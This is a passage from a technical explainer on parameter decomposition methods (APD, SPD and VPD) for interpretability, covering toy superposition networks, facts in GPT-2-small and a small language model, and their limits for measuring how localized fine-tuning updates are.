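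This shrinkage would affect a count of changed mechanisms. Suppose that each of five components contains 90% of its own mechanism, and the remaining 10% of that mechanism is spread evenly over the other four components. Strengthening one true mechanism by 10% would then appear as an 11% increase in its component and a 0.3% decrease in each of the others. Counting every nonzero change would give five changed mechanisms instead of one, but ignoring changes below 1% would give the correct count.

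### More functions than neurons

In the second network, which Braun and colleagues call a model of compressed computation, 50 neurons help compute 100 functions. The network takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, and the correct output for each input x is x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix turns the inputs into a list of 1,000 numbers. A residual connection carries this list past the neurons and adds their output to it, and the transpose of the matrix converts the sum into 100 outputs. Since the residual connection already supplies x, the neurons only need to add ReLU(x).

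A simple solution would give one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this and computed all 100 functions about equally well, though not very accurately. For an input of 1, it gave about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

APD started with 130 components, because some usually become inactive during training, and it found one for each of the 100 functions. To compare these components with the full network, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly a given input feeds into each neuron by how strongly that neuron affects the corresponding output. Each component used nearly the same neurons as the full network for its function, although again with some shrinkage.

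They also removed half of the components at random. The error usually rose only a little if the components for the active inputs remained, but it rose a lot if they were removed. The exceptions occurred because some components also carried part of a second function, so removing one damaged both functions.

The choice of k caused some of these errors. Each input is nonzero 1% of the time, so on average one of the 100 inputs is active. Raising k from 1 to 1.28 reduced the number of components that handled two complete functions, but APD then spread some functions over several components. Both errors would distort a test of localization, because an update to two functions can look like a change to one mechanism if one component handles both, and an update to one function can look like a change to three mechanisms if it is spread over three components.

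Braun and colleagues also had no independent proof that the network contains one mechanism per function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, later concluded that APD had split the neurons' input weights correctly but their output weights incorrectly, probably because of a poor choice of k. They consider the output weights a single component of rank 50. A change to the output weights for one function affects one of 100 mechanisms under APD's decomposition, but under the later one, any change to the output weights, however extensive, affects the same single mechanism.

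### Mechanisms spread over two layers

Braun and colleagues then divided the 50 neurons between two successive layers and trained the network on the same task. The network learned to compute each function with neurons from both layers. APD, starting with 200 components, again found components that matched individual functions, and these included weights from both layers. More components covered two functions than in the one-layer network. Forcing each component to have rank one in each layer fixed this and also almost stopped functions from spreading over several components.

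In a decomposition that works across layers, a coordinated change to two layers can count as a change to one mechanism, where a matrix-by-matrix count would give at least two. But APD is biased toward mechanisms within a single layer, because its simplicity loss adds up the penalty matrix by matrix. A computation spread over two layers can therefore incur a larger penalty than the same computation in one, and Braun and colleagues expect APD to have more trouble finding it.

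The clearest case of known mechanisms is a network in the paper's appendix. Braun and colleagues set its weights by hand, so APD's errors are easiest to identify there. The network approximates four trigonometric functions, each with 10 neurons of its own, usually spread over two layers. A separate input switches each function on or off. APD mostly assigned one function to each component, but it moved some weights to the wrong component and gave nonzero values to some weights that are zero in the network. Braun and colleagues say that they picked this result from many runs and that small changes in the settings gave very different results. APD was least reliable on this network, and they suspect that it has more difficulty with hand-written networks than with trained ones.

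### The dispute over compressed computation

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (June 2025) challenged the usual view that the second network's 50 neurons compute 100 functions by sharing the work. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, also co-wrote the APD paper.

They found the problem in the residual connection. The random directions that represent the 100 inputs overlap slightly, so reading one input back also picks up interference from the other 99. Training pushes the neurons to correct this interference as well as compute ReLU(x), so their actual target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small, unintended connections between inputs.

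Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's advantage over the simple solution grew with the size of M and vanished without M. The neurons' directions were also concentrated in the part of the input space associated with the 50 largest eigenvalues of M, which suggests that the network was fitting M. To check whether M had merely helped training find a good way to compute the 100 functions, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. The error immediately rose to that of the simple solution or higher, so the network had apparently not learned a method that works without M.

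Braun and colleagues chose the term "compressed computation" because they suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than true computation in superposition should.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) accept the criticism and propose a replacement network. They remove the residual connection, which removes M, and train on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half its functions and 0 on the rest, while another has an error of 0.71 on all of them. Both have an average squared error of about 0.5, but the average fourth power is 0.5 for the first and about 0.25 for the second. The new loss therefore favors networks that compute every function moderately well.

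When trained on squared error, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network learned only half of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well, and the simple solution's loss was about 28 times higher than the network's. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether these sets identify the inputs, the researchers took the activations produced by one input and placed them on the neurons belonging to another. The largest output was then always the second input's. Given the list of sets, three numbers are enough to build a network whose loss is only 13% higher than the trained one's.

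They plan to test APD and its successor, SPD, on this network, but had not reported results by July 2026.

The dispute weakens the claim that APD found the correct mechanisms. Braun and colleagues counted 100 components for 100 functions as a success, but a network that mostly fits M along 50 directions may not have 100 separate mechanisms for computing ReLU. The dispute doesn't invalidate APD's ablation results, which describe the original network regardless of what it computes.

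### Planting a change in a known mechanism

No one seems to have published an experiment where they change a known mechanism in one of these networks and then try to recover the change through a parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues mention model editing only as a future use of APD.

The closest result is in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which describes a way to decompose only the part of a network that handles chosen inputs. Given inputs 5, 10 and 15 in the original compressed-computation network, the method recovered exactly three input-weight mechanisms, one for each input, and none became active on other inputs. A decomposition can therefore isolate a few mechanisms when the researcher chooses the inputs. A localization test is harder because it starts from the change in the weights.

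The missing experiment would take little compute on the 40-feature superposition network, whose matrix W has only 400 weights. One researcher would decompose W. A second would lengthen one column of W by 10%, add random noise to all the weights, and give the first researcher the difference between the new and old matrices. The first researcher would then fit this difference with the components and name the mechanism that changed. The second researcher should change the true column of W, not the component that APD found for it, so that the test also checks whether the component matches the column.

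This test would be easy with perfect components, because noise with the same norm as the planted change would typically alter a mechanism's estimated strength by about 0.5%, compared with the planted 10%. Any serious failure would therefore point to shrinkage or to components that mix several mechanisms. The researchers could then repeat the test with changes to 3, 10 and all 40 columns, each with the same total norm, to check that the procedure doesn't always report only a few mechanisms.

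The experiment could also measure how much a change to one mechanism affects the rest of the network. Because this network uses W twice, lengthening a column by 10% increases the feature's effect on its own output by 21% before the ReLU, and its interference with the other outputs by 10%. An update confined to one mechanism can therefore change the outputs for other features.

In a harder version, we could retrain Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network to double its output for one input and leave the other 99 functions alone. We would know which function should change, but not which weights training would alter. Each input shares neurons with up to about 54 others, so training might adjust many of those functions' weights to cancel the interference. We could then compare the decomposition's result with the known sets of neurons.

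### What kept APD to small networks

Even if APD passed these tests, it would be difficult to use on a language model. Researchers would have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms the model uses on a typical input. In the toy networks, they could work out a sensible value because they had set how often each input would be active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also report that APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

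Gradient attributions can also be badly wrong, because they use the effect of a tiny change to estimate the effect of removing a whole component. Suppose an attention head puts almost all its weight on one earlier word. Slightly weakening the component responsible would barely affect this, so its attribution would be close to zero, even if removing it entirely would shift the head's attention elsewhere and change the output. APD might then leave an essential component out of the top k. The attributions also take a lot of computation, since APD computes a separate gradient for every output. The compressed-computation network needs 100 gradients, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 without a further approximation.

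Memory is an even bigger obstacle, because every component is as large as the network. VPD later decomposed 28 million weights. Using 10,000 full-size components for that many weights would mean storing 280 billion numbers, or more than a terabyte at 32-bit precision. Braun and colleagues suggested restricting components to low rank and to a few layers, which would avoid most of this memory use.

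## Stochastic decomposition, from toy networks to parts of GPT-2

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) avoids APD's memory problem by storing rank-one subcomponents instead of full-size components. Even in the largest matrices that VPD later decomposed, one subcomponent takes only 3,840 numbers, so ten thousand take at most about 38 million instead of 280 billion. SPD also drops APD's gradient attributions and fixed k. It learns which subcomponents an input needs by removing some at random and checking whether the output changes.

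### How SPD works

SPD approximates each weight matrix as a sum of C subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

The researcher chooses C, which can exceed the matrix's rank, and SPD keeps APD's faithfulness loss.

Each subcomponent has its own small neural network that predicts its causal importance, g, for each input, and SPD clips the prediction to between 0 and 1. In their toy experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues gave most of these networks 16 hidden neurons and a single number as input, V·a, where a is the list of activations that enters the matrix.

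SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is uniform between 0 and 1, so m is uniform between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and complete removal. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6.

The stochastic reconstruction loss measures how much the output changes when the masked subcomponents replace the original weights. It uses KL divergence for language models and squared error for the toy networks. Masking every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal, so SPD adds a layerwise version that masks one matrix at a time.

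Setting every g to 1 would satisfy both reconstruction losses without identifying anything as removable. SPD therefore adds a penalty on importance, equal to a coefficient β times the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents. Gradient descent adjusts the read vectors, write vectors and small networks together, while the original weights stay fixed.

A simple case shows what β does. Suppose that a subcomponent contributes an amount c to a network's only output. With a mask between g and 1, the average squared error is c²(1 − g)²/3. If p = 1, and we ignore the layerwise loss, SPD minimizes

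c²(1 − g)²/3 + βg

The best value of g is 1 − 3β/(2c²), or zero if that is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues used β = 0.003 for the smaller superposition network. At that value, a subcomponent that contributes 1 has an importance of 0.9955, and any subcomponent that contributes less than about 0.067 has an importance of zero. A subcomponent with zero importance can therefore still have a small effect, and β determines how large that effect can be. A fine-tuning update could strengthen many such subcomponents until their effects matter.

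### Why random removal replaces attributions

SPD removes subcomponents, partly or almost entirely, and reruns the network instead of estimating the effect of a removal from gradients. It removes many at once, which matters when their effects cancel. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues consider two components that push the output in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the researchers count both as causally important. If the two contribute +1 and −1, independent uniform masks between 0 and 1 produce an average squared error of 1/6. SPD can reduce this error by raising both importances.

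Random masks also make training more stable. APD updates only the top k components selected for each input, so a needed component outside the top k gets no correction. In SPD, even a subcomponent with a predicted importance of zero is usually partly present, so gradient descent can correct that prediction if it is wrong.

SPD also does not shrink its pieces as APD does. Its subcomponents already have rank one, so it needs no penalty on singular values. It instead penalizes the importance g, which sets only the lowest mask value allowed. An importance of 0.95 means SPD can remove up to 5% of a subcomponent, but the subcomponent itself can keep its full size.

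SPD can still miss backup mechanisms. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the right output, SPD can satisfy its losses by giving one an importance of 1 and the other an importance of 0, because the first is then always present. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that some networks compensate for a missing part, so a subcomponent can be causally important even if removing it would leave the output unchanged. The backup is the greater worry for a localization test, because fine-tuning could change it and a list of the subcomponents that were important before fine-tuning would leave it out.

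### Results on the toy networks

In both superposition networks, the subcomponents matched the columns of W with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. Their lengths averaged 99.3% of the columns' lengths in the smaller network and 101.0% in the larger one, compared with 89% and 94% for APD. Bushnaq and colleagues started the run on the smaller network with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each matched one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Different random seeds gave the same result.

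They then made these networks harder to decompose by inserting an identity matrix, I, between the two steps:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The identity matrix passes everything through unchanged, but a decomposition might still wrongly split it into a separate piece for every feature. Methods that decompose activations are prone to this kind of error, called feature splitting, and find finer features as researchers allow them more features. SPD found five subcomponents for W and two for I in the smaller network, and 40 for W and 10 for I in the larger one, as Bushnaq and colleagues had predicted. APD failed on this task.

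SPD stops at two pieces because the pieces must sum to the weights. A rank-one matrix that passes one feature's direction through unchanged has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1. Five such pieces would have a total trace of 5, so they cannot sum to the two-by-two identity matrix, whose trace is 2.

In the compressed-computation network, SPD split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. Each used nearly the same neurons as the original network did for that function, with less shrinkage than in APD. However, the 100 inputs have their own directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and these are almost certainly linearly independent. One can therefore split the input weights into one rank-one piece per input whatever the neurons compute, apart from any weights that no input reaches. So the result doesn't settle whether the network has 100 mechanisms,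 which Bhagat and colleagues had disputed.

SPD also decomposed networks with the neurons spread over two and three layers. In the three-layer network, which has 51 neurons and 102 functions, it found subcomponents for each function in all three layers. APD could not reliably decompose anything that deep. But SPD's results for both networks varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents' effects were consistently a little too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes SPD's remaining sensitivity to settings as "non-trivial".

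SPD also keeps some of APD's bias towards mechanisms within a single layer, because a mechanism with one subcomponent in each of three layers adds three importances to the penalty.

### Fifty pieces of one mechanism

The number of subcomponents can differ from the number of mechanisms, as it does in the output weights of the compressed-computation network. SPD split these weights into 50 subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched on any single input, only one subcomponent of the input weights became important, but many subcomponents of the output weights did. They therefore consider the 50 output subcomponents a single component of rank 50.

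If all 50 subcomponents have an importance of 1 on every input, SPD never removes any of them, so its losses don't favor one set of 50 over another. Suppose fine-tuning doubles what a single neuron writes. This update changes one subcomponent if each subcomponent reads one neuron, but it may change all 50 if they read mixtures of neurons. The weights and the update are the same in both cases, and after the subcomponents are grouped, one component has changed in each.

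The value of β also affects the count. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too high, the output weights split into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as in APD's decomposition. The importances then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose, which showed that the finer split was wrong.

The following table compares the number of subcomponents with the number of components after grouping. The totals for the last two networks assume that every function has one subcomponent in each layer's input weights.

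| Network | Subcomponents | Components after grouping |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superposition, 5 features | 5 | 5 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 40 | 40 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | 7 | 6 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | 50 | 41 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 150 | 101 |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 250 | 101 |
| Compressed computation, three layers | 357 | 103 |

Bushnaq and colleagues could group the subcomponents by eye because they knew what to expect. In a language model, researchers need a grouping algorithm, and SPD did not include one.

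Grouping can also make an update look more localized than it is, because the rank-50 component counts as one mechanism although it contains half of the 100,000 weights that SPD decomposed in the one-layer network. A localization claim should therefore include the rank of the changed components as well as their number.

### Adapting SPD to sequences

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. SPD's original importance networks use activations from only one position in the text at a time, which can be too little information. In the paper's example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", an importance network gives the same output for both occurrences of "bank" if their activations are the same, although the second probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager".

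They therefore let each prediction draw on the whole sequence through a small attention layer with information about word order. This slowed training on sequences of 1,024 tokens to six steps a second, from ten when the importance network read only the activations at one position. They also added a reconstruction loss with every mask set to g, which is less noisy than one with random masks.

They first tested this on a two-layer transformer with one attention head in each layer and no MLPs. It receives sequences of up to 64 tokens in which a special marker appears twice, at a random position and at the end, and has to predict the token that followed the first marker. The usual solution, called an induction head, has two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to the marker and records that the marker came before it. In the second layer, the final marker attends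 to that token and copies it.

Besides its query and key matrices, each attention head has a value matrix, which determines what it copies. Christensen and Smith allowed 100 subcomponents per matrix. Five of the six matrices needed only one, and the second layer's value matrix needed 11. The subcomponents were important at nearly the right positions. In the first layer, for example, the query subcomponent mattered at the token after the marker, and the value subcomponent only at the marker.

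They checked the result by setting the masks to the predicted importances, and the output differed from the original by a KL divergence of about 0.0001. To test their account of the first layer, in which the key subcomponent matches each token with the position after it, they removed the position information from the token after the marker. Its attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09. SPD also matched the original output with fewer pieces than a method that removes singular values one at a time.

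The decomposition matched the network's internal computation less closely than its output. The attention patterns diverged by only 0.002 in the second layer but by 0.385 in the first. The first-layer difference may be harmless, since the task depends only on what one token attends to in that layer. But a decomposition can evidently reproduce the output almost perfectly without reproducing everything the network does.

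It is also unclear how many mechanisms the 11 value subcomponents represent. Christensen and Smith think the network needs more than one direction to distinguish 128 possible tokens. On average, about five of the 11 are important for the token being copied, so they don't always act together as the 50 output pieces do. An update that changed how the network copies a single token might appear in about five subcomponents, although most people would call copying one mechanism.

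### Two facts in GPT-2-small

Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with about 124 million parameters. They trained the decomposition on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", whose last words GPT-2 predicts correctly. For this run they used a simpler importance network without the attention layer, so the result doesn't test their main change to SPD.

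Because most of GPT-2 is irrelevant to the two training sentences, a decomposition can use the spare weights to build a new mechanism instead of finding the original one. In the extreme case, a few subcomponents in the last layer could produce "golf", and SPD could then mark the real mechanism in earlier layers as unimportant. Christensen and Smith often saw decompositions that kept more subcomponents than necessary in the last layer so that the other layers could have very few.

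To prevent this, they used partial reconstruction losses, which replace a random subset of the decomposed layers and leave the rest of GPT-2 unchanged. A trick that depends on one layer then fails whenever the subset omits that layer, and it may also clash with the original weights elsewhere. They weighted these losses 100 times as heavily as the ordinary stochastic ones. Training a decomposition only on a small fine-tuning dataset would carry the same danger, because it could produce a few neat mechanisms that the model does not have.

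The finished decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were important only for the Bryant sentence, one at the token "obe" and one at "Bryant", and one was important only for the Woods sentence, at "Woods". To check that these directions also mattered in GPT-2 itself, Christensen and Smith edited its original weights:

W ← W − (ûᵀWv̂)ûv̂ᵀ

where v̂ and û are a subcomponent's read and write vectors scaled to length one. After the edit, the matrix no longer writes anything along û in response to v̂. This made GPT-2 much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, the largest drop required editing both directions. They also tried the edits on 100 statements of fact generated by GPT-5, and report that unrelated examples were largely unaffected.

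This edit differs slightly from removing the subcomponent, because the factor ûᵀWv̂ measures everything the matrix does along those two directions, including the contributions of overlapping subcomponents. With the three subcomponents in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the factor is 1.5, so the edit removes 50% more than the chosen subcomponent contains. The result shows that these directions matter in GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence that the subcomponents are separate mechanisms.

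It also doesn't establish that the edited directions store the link between athlete and sport. They might instead help GPT-2 recognize the names, in which case the edits would also damage other facts about the two men, such as their nationality. Christensen and Smith do not report testing for this damage. They did give the model "The most famous athlete in golf is", and it still answered "Tiger Woods". But that prompt doesn't contain his name, so it probably barely activated the edited direction, and the model could have answered correctly whether the direction stores the link to the sport or helps recognize the name.

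The location of the facts is also uncertain. Christensen and Smith applied causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores the activations of one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. The results suggested that one could edit the facts anywhere from the first to the sixth MLP layer. Yet for the Bryant sentence, the model still gave the answer when they set to zero the whole MLP layer where editing would work best. They conclude that the fact is not stored there. The result is less conclusive than they claim, because another layer might hold a second copy, but it does show that the best place to change a fact need not be a place the model depends on. Fine-tuning might likewise change an answer through a layer that played no essential part in producing the old one.

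### What a localization test would still need

Christensen and Smith chose their edits to fit particular subcomponents, so the edits were local by design. A localization test has to start from an update that training produced, and the GPT-2 decomposition could not support such a test.

One reason is that Christensen and Smith decomposed only part of the model. They do not list the matrices they decomposed. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe Christensen and Smith's work as covering a single layer of GPT-2-small in one place and parts of a larger model in another. The second description fits better, because computing the partial losses involves choosing among several decomposed layers. The reinforcement-learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed nearly every matrix, and a decomposition of only some matrices would miss changes to the rest.

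Even in the decomposed matrices, SPD could link only 96 subcomponents to what GPT-2 does with the two sentences. The others were needed to make the subcomponents add up to the original weights, but training on these sentences did nothing to match them to what GPT-2 does with other text. If an update to legal or mathematical skills mostly changed these other subcomponents, we would learn nothing about mechanisms by counting them.

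The run also allowed only 768 subcomponents per matrix, which is the number of dimensions GPT-2-small uses to represent each token. A full-rank matrix needs all 768 just to reproduce its weights. The run therefore could not use more subcomponents than dimensions, as SPD had done in the toy network to separate five features in two dimensions.

A decomposition of the whole model on a large body of text would solve these problems, but random masks can also miss damaging combinations of removals. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents all have zero importance on some input. Half add 0.01 to an output and half subtract 0.01, so together they contribute nothing. Independent random masks typically change the output by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 that subtract would change it by 5, but random sampling would essentially never produce that combination. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody who used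 SPD had measured how well a decomposition withstands removals chosen to do the most damage.

This matters for localization because fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random. If a higher output reduces the training loss, gradient descent tends to strengthen the subcomponents that add to it and weaken those that subtract. Changing each of the 1,000 subcomponents by 10% in this way would raise the output by 1, even though SPD had rated each of them unimportant. VPD uses adversarial masks, which it finds by searching for the most damaging combinations.

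## A whole small language model: adversarial decomposition

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned importances, and adds a search for the removals that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model.

### Searching for the worst removal

Each subcomponent's mask is still m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is its predicted importance. SPD draws r at random. VPD also uses gradient ascent to look for values of r that move the output as far as possible from the original. It runs the model with masked weights, measures the KL divergence from the original output, and calculates how the divergence would change with each r. It then moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping each value between 0 and 1, and repeats these steps several times. Meanwhile, the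 subcomponents and the importance network train to reduce the divergence.

The search can exploit only subcomponents that the importance network has rated at least partly removable. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls this a stress test of both the subcomponents and the importance ratings. In the earlier example of 1,000 subcomponents with small, opposing effects, gradient ascent would quickly find the damaging combination that random masks miss, because the gradient shows which direction each subcomponent pushes the output.

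A thorough search at every training step would take too long, so VPD keeps one set of r values throughout training and takes three steps of gradient ascent on each new batch. Because the r values carry over to new text, they can't easily be tuned to the details of one text. Training also includes SPD's random masks, with equal weight, mainly to keep training from stalling early on. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch, take more steps and use the same r values for all the texts in the batch.

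The importance network is much larger than SPD's. It is a single eight-layer transformer that receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices at every position in the text. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. A network of that size could select the important subcomponents by very complicated rules, so the other constraints on the decomposition matter.

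### A lookup table that reproduces every output

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to explain why unimportant components must be removable in any combination. For each input x in a dataset, make up a low-rank component θₓ that produces the right output for that input by itself:

f(x | θₓ) = f(x | θ)

In this construction, θₓ has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. A last component, equal to θ minus the sum of the others, has an importance of 0 on every input.

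Like the separately trained networks in the discussion of APD, these components sum to the network's weights, and each input needs only one of them. But they are just a lookup table of the dataset. We can construct them without looking inside the network, and they won't work on new inputs. If we wrote a fine-tuning update in terms of them, we would learn nothing about the network's mechanisms by counting the components that changed.

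The table fails once we allow other combinations of components. On input x₁, the component for x₂ has zero importance, so adding it should make no difference. But f(x₁ | θₓ₁ + θₓ₂) need not equal f(x₁ | θₓ₁), because the second component is an unrelated set of weights. In a sound decomposition, the components that explain one input can be combined with those that explain another and still give the right output on both. A localization claim relies on this, because it combines the components that matter on different inputs into one list.

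Running the model with each mask set to g does not test for this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues use the resulting loss only for evaluation, and report that training on it could easily make it almost zero without capturing any more of the model's computation. Christensen and Smith did train on it, along with random masks. The divergence of about 0.0001 they measured on their induction network with each mask set to g is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

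### Pieces with two jobs, and what is left over

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two mechanisms. If the mechanisms read different directions, V_A and V_B, but write the same direction U, their sum is U(V_A + V_B)ᵀ, which also has rank one. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents with two unrelated roles, one when the input pointed strongly along the read vector and the other when it pointed strongly against it.

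The penalty on importance does not separate such pairs, because one subcomponent that is important at half of all positions costs the same as two that are each important at a quarter. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty. When importances are all 0 or 1, it equals

f · log₂(1 + n)

for each subcomponent, where n is the number of positions in the batch at which the subcomponent is important, and f is that number as a share of all positions. A training batch has 32,768 positions. A subcomponent that is important at half of them costs 0.5 × 14 = 7, and two that are each important at a quarter cost 2 × 0.25 × 13 = 6.5, so splitting is cheaper. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best one. A different formula might split the weights differently and so change the count.

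A bug in SPD had also affected how many parts it split the compressed-computation network's output weights into at high values of β. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the splitting to the function that produced the importances, which could make masks slightly negative. Fixing the bug largely removes the splitting.

VPD also has a residual component for each matrix, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents. It can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation that the subcomponents leave out. VPD prevents this by fixing the residual's importance at zero, letting the search remove it, and penalizing its size. At the end of training, the mean square of its entries was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015.

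That is about 150 times the tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used to decide whether RL had changed a weight. The residual component has little effect on the model's output, but if a base model and its fine-tuned version were decomposed separately, their residual components could differ by more than the fine-tuning update itself.

### The model and its pieces

The language model is a four-layer transformer with about 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text, for 100,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens. They decomposed 24 matrices, six in each layer, but not the embedding matrix, which this model uses both to turn tokens into activations and to turn the final activations into scores for the next token. The embedding matrix has about 39 million parameters, more than half of the model's total, and the decomposition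 could not account for any changes that fine-tuning made to it.

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. The table shows how many were alive in each layer at the end, and how many had an importance above zero at an average position in the text.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive | Used per position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
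| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The model therefore uses about 2% of its alive subcomponents at each position, or between eight and nine per matrix, although the matrices can have a rank of up to 768. Many subcomponents have a recognizable role. In the second layer's attention matrices, for example, one responds to "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Some are important at almost every position, such as a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent in the same layer that together direct attention to recent tokens (96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively).

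A commenter on the forum post announcing VPD worried that the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. The commenter suspected that the circuits most worth understanding are useful on many tokens, and that a circuit for deception might be rare in pretraining but active much more often after further training. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that VPD can find pieces that matter almost everywhere, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens. They concede that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

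This limitation matters for fine-tuning, which may well change general behaviors such as tone or format. VPD's losses do little to separate mechanisms that are always on, just as SPD's losses did not favor one set of 50 output subcomponents over another in the compressed-computation network. A change to one of these mechanisms could then appear as a change to several subcomponents.

### How closely the pieces reproduce the model

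The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 on held-out text. Bushnaq and colleagues compared this with the loss when subcomponents replace the original matrices, without the residual component. They also used the original model's training curve to find what share of its pretraining compute the model had used when it reached each loss.

| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
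|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with g above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each subcomponent at strength g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with g above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all the subcomponents at full strength, the loss is almost the same as the original model's. With the importances as masks, the loss is 0.28 higher, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token is about 24% lower. The original model reached this loss after 9.4% of its pretraining. Such percentages exaggerate small differences because the loss falls very slowly late in training. Even a loss 0.01 higher lowers the percentage by 17.6 points. The only comparable figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for a method that replaced the activations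 of a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained with about the same compute efficiency.

The table also shows that the subcomponents that the importance network scores at zero are collectively useful. Removing them all and keeping the rest at full strength raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94.

Judging from these figures, the decomposition's own error might hide a fine-tuning effect smaller than 0.28. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on legal text by 0.10, and we decompose both models and compare them using importances as masks. If the masks add 0.28 to each model's loss, we still see the full improvement. If they add 0.28 to the base model's loss but 0.38 to the tuned model's, the improvement disappears. The 0.28 gap is therefore not a strict limit on what we can detect. It is also an average over general text, so the gap on legal text could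 be larger or smaller.

The keep-only and remove-only tests avoid most of this problem because they leave the original weights intact. But the error still affects which subcomponents seem worth examining. An improvement of 0.10 could come largely from subcomponents with zero importance, so testing only the important ones could miss it.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to parameter decomposition is the transcoder, a separate, wider network trained to imitate one of the model's MLP layers with only a few of its own units active at a time. A per-layer transcoder replaces the output of one layer, and a cross-layer transcoder also contributes to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with VPD's important subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose.

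VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same number of active pieces, whether the researchers counted pieces per matrix or per MLP layer. It also did so at the same total number of active weights. But the comparison favored VPD, because the researchers trained it to reproduce the model's final output and trained the transcoders in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations.

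When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage. The results depended on whether each transcoder received clean activations from the original model or activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained and tested on clean activations raised the loss by 0.18 with 32 active units per layer and by about 0.23 with 16. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42, with little difference between the test conditions. Transcoders trained on clean activations but tested on activations with errors raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. Those trained on activations with errors but tested on clean ones raised it by 1.6 to 2.2.

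Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with errors learned both to imitate the MLP layers and to compensate for one another's mistakes. They consider VPD's higher loss in the matched tests an expected result of being faithful to the model. That is plausible, but the results don't show how much of VPD's loss comes from faithfulness and how much from ordinary approximation error.

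VPD's stability is probably more useful for studying fine-tuning than a slightly lower loss would be, because an update to an early layer changes the activations that reach later ones. VPD's subcomponents also add up to nearly all of the original weights, so one can write a weight update in terms of them. A transcoder has its own weights, and one can't divide an update to the model's matrices among its units in a comparable way.

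### Stronger attacks

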